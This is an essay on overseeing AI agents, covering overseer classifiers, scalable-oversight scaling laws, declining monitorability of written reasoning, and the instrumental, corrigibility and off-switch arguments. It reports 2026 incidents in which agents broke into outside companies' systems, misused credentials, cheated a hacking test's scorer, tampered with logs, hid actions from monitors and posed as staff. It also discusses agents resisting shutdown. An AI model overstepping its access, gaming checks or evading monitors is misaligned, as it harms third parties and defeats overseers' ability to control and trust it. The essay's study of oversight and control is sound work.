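An overseer's failures are hard to find, even though it does one narrow job. People see the actions it blocks, but the harmful ones it misses are mixed in with the sound ones it allows. In the two-stage example, about one allowed action in 5,800 is harmful. A person who checked allowed actions at random, spending two minutes on each, would need nearly 200 hours, on average, to find a harmful one.

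Testing the overseer on cases with known answers is much faster. An overseer that catches all of 300 varied harmful actions probably misses no more than about 1% of similar ones. Its owner can repeat the test whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. Collecting 300 real cases is hard, as Anthropic's 52 show, so testers usually have to invent some, and these may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

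Outside testers can help check a supplier's work. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. Across the shared and unshared attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unshared attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

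People can therefore check an overseer's results on known kinds of harm without understanding how it reaches them. This isn't enough to support the third premise if the agents do work that people can't judge at all, because then nobody can provide the correct answers to check the overseer against.

### When the agent is more capable than the overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, called Houdini. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

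P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in that game. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9%. They then fitted lines relating each model's skill in a game to its general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

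| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimate in the table, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. All the estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps help when the game favours the overseer, but a single step is best when the game strongly favours the model being overseen.

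These percentages don't predict how often an overseer would miss a cloud agent's mistakes. Engels and colleagues told the stronger model to defeat the overseer, whereas most of the agents described so far were trying to help. The games were also simple, and the models are now old. The differences between the games are more useful. In debates, greater capability helped the judge but did little for the debater. In Backdoor Code, it helped the model hiding the flaw more than the one looking for it. People who design oversight can therefore choose tasks that favour the overseer, such as requiring an agent to prove that a change is safe rather than requiring the overseer to prove that it is dangerous.

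Later results don't settle how oversight scales. *The Oversight Gap* found no relation between a model's general ability and its monitoring score, but it tested only nine models, too few to reveal anything except a large effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a method with formal guarantees for agents that take many steps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Simpler monitors, such as Claude Code's classifier, are already widely used.

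### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may detect why an agent is about to delete a server, which isn't clear from the command alone. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include evidence of misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that its concern rests largely on such tests, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also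 reports a decrease in monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack quotes the card as calling this decrease "substantial".

OpenAI still monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools. It regards training the model to behave well as the main protection, and monitoring as an additional layer against misbehaviour that the monitors detect. Its researchers also use monitoring to find where the model needs improvement. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on written reasoning.

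OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better is also harder to interpret because Astra is harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but a monitor that relies on readable reasoning could also raise fewer flags because there is less of it to read. The overview doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

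The problem may grow with later models. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying its looped Transformer design and taking it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI's effects, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning monitorable.

This decline doesn't directly weaken Claude Code's classifier, because the classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. A check on actions can stop a deletion regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand, and a check on reasoning may reveal a bad purpose behind actions that look routine.

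### What a second model costs

Checking every action with a second model takes time and money. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a decision typically took 3.2 seconds. At that rate, an agent that takes 30 actions an hour would wait about a minute and a half each hour, which is tolerable except in the most urgent repairs.

Suppose, for illustration, that each check costs one cent. The company with 144,000 actions a day would pay $1,440 a day, far less than it would pay 200 reviewers. A cloud provider whose agents took 100 million actions a day would pay $1 million a day. Atindriyo Sanyal, a co-founder of the monitoring company Galileo, said at a Cisco conference that using models as judges doesn't scale to millions of transactions, according to TechTarget. Sanyal had a product to promote, since Galileo, which Cisco has bought, offers a smaller and cheaper model for the job. But OpenAI also says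 that monitoring Astra has a "significant compute cost".

Companies can save money by checking less or by checking in stages. Claude Code's cheap first stage clears more than 90% of sound actions, so the slower second stage handles only what the first doesn't clear. Companies can also use smaller overseers, which can work for some tasks. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), an inexpensive general-purpose model that watched a conversation significantly reduced another model's success at manipulating the person in it.

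A cheap overseer may also miss more harmful actions. When Wu and colleagues gave a weaker model the report of observed effects, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for the stronger model. TechTarget found that industry observers disagreed on whether specialised models would save companies money, and it found no proof yet that these models judge agents reliably at scale. A company could reserve the expensive overseer for changes that might cause widespread damage, but it would need a reliable way to identify those changes.

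### Who watches the watcher

The regress objection is that if people can't trust an agent without an overseer, it is hard to see why they should trust an overseer without another one. Adding more AI overseers doesn't answer this objection. Under Hossain and colleagues' formula, if the correlation between judges is ρ, they are never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent judges, however many a company adds. That limit is about 4.8 judges at a correlation of 0.21 and about 1.8 at 0.56.

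An overseer arguably needs less trust than an agent because it has less power. Claude Code's classifier can allow or refuse an action but can't take one itself. If it fails, it either blocks useful work or leaves the agent as free as it would have been without an overseer. The second failure still matters if a company gave the agent wider permissions because it was relying on the overseer.

The chain of overseers can also include people, who test the last overseer against known answers, and software, which enforces limits that don't depend on any model's judgement. If an overseer wrongly approves deleting a storage volume, the deletion still fails if the agent's role lacks permission to delete. If the job requires that permission, a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion gives the owner a chance to recover the data.

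## Whether capable agents would keep to limits, and the wider debate on control

Most of the controls described so far work best on an agent that isn't looking for a way around them. In tests at several AI companies in 2026, agents looked for a way around such controls and often found one. The implications for cloud customers depend largely on why the agents did this.

### Errors, workarounds and escapes

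An agent can cross a limit by mistake, work around it because it blocks the task, or try to escape human control for good. For example, an agent assigned to speed up a shop's checkout page might be told not to touch the payment database.

| Failure | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It changes the payment database because someone labelled it a test copy | Correct information |
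| Workaround | It finds its access blocked and uses an engineer's password | A block without gaps, or an honest way to finish the task |
| Escape | It copies itself to an outside server so that nobody can switch it off | Only controls that hold against an agent working to defeat them |

Saying that an agent has an aim means only that it keeps changing its methods to reach the same result, not that it has feelings. Testers may not be able to identify the aim from the agent's log, because an agent that hides its activity from a monitor could be protecting a shortcut in its current task or preparing to escape control later. They can learn more by changing the conditions. An agent that is only taking a shortcut should stop once it has an honest way to finish the task, while one that is trying to escape should keep trying even after the task is over.

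Agents make errors in ordinary work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that exposed a company's passwords in ten sessions over three weeks. The project's instructions had sent it to a file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service each time. No one has identified a purpose for the leak. NordLayer, which found the case with its own monitoring product, also found an employee who asked an assistant for another route to documents that the company's official connection blocked. The route worked, but the workaround was the employee's idea. The PocketOS agent is harder to classify, since it may have misjudged what it was deleting but also used a credential that its task didn't call for.

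### The laboratory incidents

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* list incidents in which AI models went beyond the limits of a test.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Model's developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems |
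| 5 August | Meta | A Muse model broke into another company's systems |
| 5 August | Anthropic | A model invented online identities to win approval for malicious code |
| August | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 left its test environment to look up answers |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini had broken into three companies in May |

The Hugging Face breach is the incident outsiders know most about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent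 days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

All this effort went into a better score, so the breach looks like a very large workaround. An agent aiming for lasting freedom would have had little obvious reason to spend days on a test, although it might have sought a good score so that OpenAI would release it. A reader of one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence proposed the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and hiding information helped. The investigator still called the incident a major warning shot, perhaps the last one people will get.

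Six days was too short to find the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and one of the intrusions had gone unnoticed for months. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic attributed the July cases to failures in its test environments. Security experts quoted by Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls*, drew the wider lesson that organisations need better control over what their agents can reach. The UK government's AI Security Institute,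 which was testing the model that invented identities, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

### From laboratory tests to cloud operations

These figures don't measure the error rate for ordinary cloud work. Many of the tests asked agents to hack something, and testers switched off safeguards in some. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* cautions that its research settings differ from customers' use of released models, because models in development may not have finished their safety training. The counts also depend on opportunity, so three victims in 141,000 runs could mean that Claude rarely tries to get out or that it rarely had the chance.

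Agents have also gone too far in work unrelated to hacking. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports at least four more OpenAI incidents, one of which began with simple requests to retrieve data. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education. Others took information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. In both cases the information was already public. The evaluator Transluce also reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack the Department's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

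AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account of published material, describes an October experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a task with no honest solution. The company told them to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. It repeatedly told them never to give up, but did not tell them to hack. About 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the real problem set, and some posed as its staff. They sent 36,411 requests to a test interface in three hours, or about five a minute for each agent. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

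An operations agent can face similar conditions. It has credentials, network access and a goal that software measures, such as clearing an alarm. If it can't repair the fault, it can still clear the alarm by raising the threshold, much as the agents at OpenAI tried to satisfy the scorer without solving the problems. This could happen without anyone removing a safeguard. The gaps in the tests were also familiar. TechTarget mentions unintended internet access and configuration errors, and Amazon admitted to a misconfigured role in the Cost Explorer case. A customer's cloud probably has more such gaps than an environment an AI company built to contain its models.

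### Pauses and incidents since the summer

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the July breach. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set its own agents to attack its defences. They found unknown software flaws, escaped closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. Training now runs without internet access.

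According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside groups, METR and Redwood, had found several weaknesses at OpenAI earlier that year, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

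Smaller organisations can also lose track of an agent under test. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a researcher's AI security tool broke into WorkOS, an American technology company, and copied customers' contact details and records of sales and support conversations. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. WorkOS noticed five days later, after the copying had ended, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a system. The researcher called the break-in an accident. How the tool left its test environment is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it got out through an error or a workaround. Origo adds that the case doesn't prove the AI formed goals of its own.

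Nothing published so far clearly shows an agent trying to escape human control permanently. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a METR report, states that no company had found clear evidence of agents seeking long-term power in production. The METR report covers agents from February and March, before the summer's incidents. The worry that more capable agents will try to escape is therefore based mainly on an argument.

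### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It can be written with five premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions by how much they help to achieve it.
2. Most goals are harder to achieve if someone switches the agent off, takes away its resources or changes its goal.
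3. The agent understands this and has some way to prevent it.
4. Preventing it costs the agent less than it gains.
5. Nothing in the agent's goal or design outweighs that gain.

The agent will therefore resist control, even if its goal is harmless. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while it is off, so without special precautions it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Bostrom called resources and survival instrumental goals because they are useful for almost any final goal. He also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, a more capable agent would not automatically come to value what people want, which supports the fifth premise.

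Critics can dispute every premise. Against the first, they can point out that today's agents are language models whose behaviour changes a lot with small changes in wording, as it did when testers removed one sentence from Claude Code's instructions. A request to restart a server also takes only minutes, which leaves an agent little time to plan for its own survival. But the agents in ExploitGym kept going for days, and companies want agents that persist at long tasks.

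In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenged the second premise. He used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would tend to protect their current desires and keep their options open, but would have no general tendency to preserve themselves or gather resources. Designers don't choose an agent's goals at random, although they can't yet specify them exactly.

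The third and fourth premises depend on access. An agent with a read-only role can't copy itself or delete the software that monitors it, even if it would gain from doing so. The premises become more plausible as companies give agents wider scope. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that continued operation or extra resources could become useful to an agent, but they deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

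The Hugging Face breach only partly fits the argument. The agents gained access and tried to alter records because doing so served another goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group", the opposite of what the robot in Omohundro's example would do. Survival is useful to an agent only while its goal depends on its survival, and one agent among 1,200 with the same goal may be dispensable.

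### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

The fifth premise would be false if designers could make an agent corrigible, meaning ready to accept correction, restriction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), using an agent with a shutdown button. The designers choose how much the agent values finishing its task and how much it values shutting down when someone presses the button.

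- If shutting down is worth less to the agent than finishing, it gains by keeping people away from the button.
- If shutting down is worth more, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving.
- If the two are worth exactly the same, it gains nothing either way, but it also has no reason to keep the button working.

A cloud agent that was merely indifferent to being shut down could remove its own off switch during routine work. While deleting idle servers to save money, for example, it might delete the one that hosts the emergency stop, which is idle nearly all the time. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions.

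*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, offers a reason for an agent to leave the switch alone. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. A perfect judge allows the action only when U is positive, so the robot's gain from deferring is

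Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. This gain is never negative. It is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an agent wants to rebuild a faulty server, which it estimates is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Its choices have these values:

- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
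- Switch off: 0
- Defer to a perfect judge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because the judge prevents the bad outcome and preserves the good one. The original game has no penalty for waiting. With a penalty c, deferring is worth 8 − c, so it is better than acting only while c is less than 4. If an outage does one unit of damage a minute, the agent should wait for an engineer who answers in three minutes but not for one who answers in ten.

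Real judges also make mistakes, which the paper shows can remove the reason to defer. Take a reviewer who approves 97% of good actions and refuses only 13.6% of bad ones, roughly the figures Anthropic reported for approval prompts. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20 ≈ 4.3

which is only 0.3 more than acting alone. Almost any delay would cancel it.

Confidence has a similar effect. If the agent puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 20%, the gain from a perfect judge falls from 4 to 0.2. The gain shrinks even if the confidence is unjustified, so an agent that is very sure but badly wrong has almost no reason to wait.

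The game also assumes that the agent cares about what the action is worth to the person. It explains why an agent with that aim and enough doubt about the action's worth would accept an off switch, but not how to build such an agent. A gateway that holds a request until someone approves it works even if the agent has no reason to accept control, provided the agent can't get past it.

### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

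Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control AI much as they control other powerful technologies. They distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it, and propose limiting that power with permissions, monitoring, audits and fail-safes. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argue that an agent that seized resources to carry out a trivial order would have terrible judgement, and they expect such an agent to fail at less important work long before anyone trusted it with more.

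The deletions at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon strongly support them, because narrower permissions would probably have prevented all three without any change in the agents' aims. The laboratory breaches can also look like ordinary carelessness. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence" as one explanation but leaves the question open.

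The reply is that permissions and closed environments are software, and capable agents are getting good at finding flaws in software. TechTarget reports that OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, which no review of permissions would have revealed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI then followed normal engineering practice by attacking its own defences, repairing them and cutting off the agents' internet access. But that takes time, and many businesses can't cut their agents off from the systems the agents are supposed to operate. Ordinary engineering seems sufficient to handle agents' errors, and also their workarounds as long as defenders find the gaps first.

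### Whether agents must also be aligned

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the off-switch paper, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise is a mistake, because people always leave something out and a more capable machine exploits the omission more thoroughly. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such an agent would ask before doing something its user might regret.

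This addresses the cases that fixed rules miss. In the earlier example of the retagged storage volume, an agent that understood why the rule existed would stop before deleting production data. It would also have no reason to silence an alarm by raising its threshold. Wiener's warning about the purposes people put into fast machines is another reason for agents to have this understanding.

Good aims don't prevent errors, however, such as deleting a live volume that has the wrong tag. An agent that satisfies its user's preferences may also act against those of the user's employer. The greatest difficulty is that nobody can yet verify an agent's aims. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good aims, but an agent that recognised the test might behave differently afterwards. Scalable oversight is partly an attempt to solve this problem, but there is still little evidence that it works. A company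 that accepts Russell's argument therefore still needs the enforced limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers oppose going that far. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. They ranked systems by autonomy, from a model that only processes text to one that writes and runs new code without human constraints, and opposed developing the last kind. Among other examples, they cite a 1980 warning of a Soviet missile attack, which people recognised as false by comparing several warning systems.

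Their argument for human oversight doesn't depend on agents having bad aims. Agents can also make mistakes or work around limits, and a person outside the process may notice problems that the software can't. The argument is most convincing for deletions, payments and leaks, where a mistake may be permanent.

It is difficult to decide what a ban should cover. Coding agents already write and run programs, often with few checks, though a role or sandbox still constrains most of them. A ban on unconstrained agents would therefore affect few products, while a ban on running new code without approval would affect a great many. Requiring a person's approval also guarantees little if that person approves six of seven dangerous commands. Mitchell's position is stronger if it reserves particular powers for people who have the time and evidence to use them.

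Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that people can't fully control an AI much more capable than themselves. The undecidability of whether a program will do harm is one of his grounds. Another is a trade-off between control and safety, which he illustrates with a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. The same choice arises when an engineer orders an agent to stop moving a database:

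- Under explicit control, it stops instantly and leaves the data half moved.
- Under implicit control, it finishes or reverses the current step and then stops.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the engineer is worried about a slow website, and pauses only the part that is slowing it.
- Under delegated control, it decides for itself when to move the data, without waiting for an order.

Each step down the list better protects the engineer from a badly chosen command but gives her less control over what happens. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both complete control and complete safety. He also puts the burden of proof on developers, since nobody has shown that such an AI can be controlled.

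Cloud teams can accept the trade-off without sharing the pessimism. They need the risk to be acceptable for a particular job, and can choose implicit control for a database move and explicit control for an agent that is leaking data. Yampolskiy's argument concerns systems far more capable than today's agents, where imperfect control would matter more because one failure might be irreversible. His argument includes no estimate of how likely that failure is or how capable a system must be before the argument applies.

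### Pacing development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons, given in a September essay, are that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that agents in the Hugging Face breach attacked targets they had no instructions to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He supports this forecast with little more than the pace of recent progress.

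Amodei proposes three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

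Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to state what pacing should achieve. Let C_AI(t) be what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) the capacity of people and institutions to understand and restrain them. The gap is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

and it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Slowing capability helps only if control keeps improving in the time gained. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin, so the formula can't show when a slowdown is needed. There is some evidence about the first quantity. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a METR study from November which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

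Critics doubt that the companies will restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination needs government support. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That position makes Chinese cooperation harder to win. Condon reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, but that Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

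Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, called for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the speed of self-improvement and the pace of development. He still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued and that OpenAI responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

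Anthropic also introduced a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help create later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has set it at 14. UNN attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure.

Pacing AI development would give cloud customers more time before the next generation of agents arrives, but it wouldn't change the permissions of agents already running. A team that has given an agent permission to delete its production database can revoke that permission today, whatever AI companies decide about pacing.
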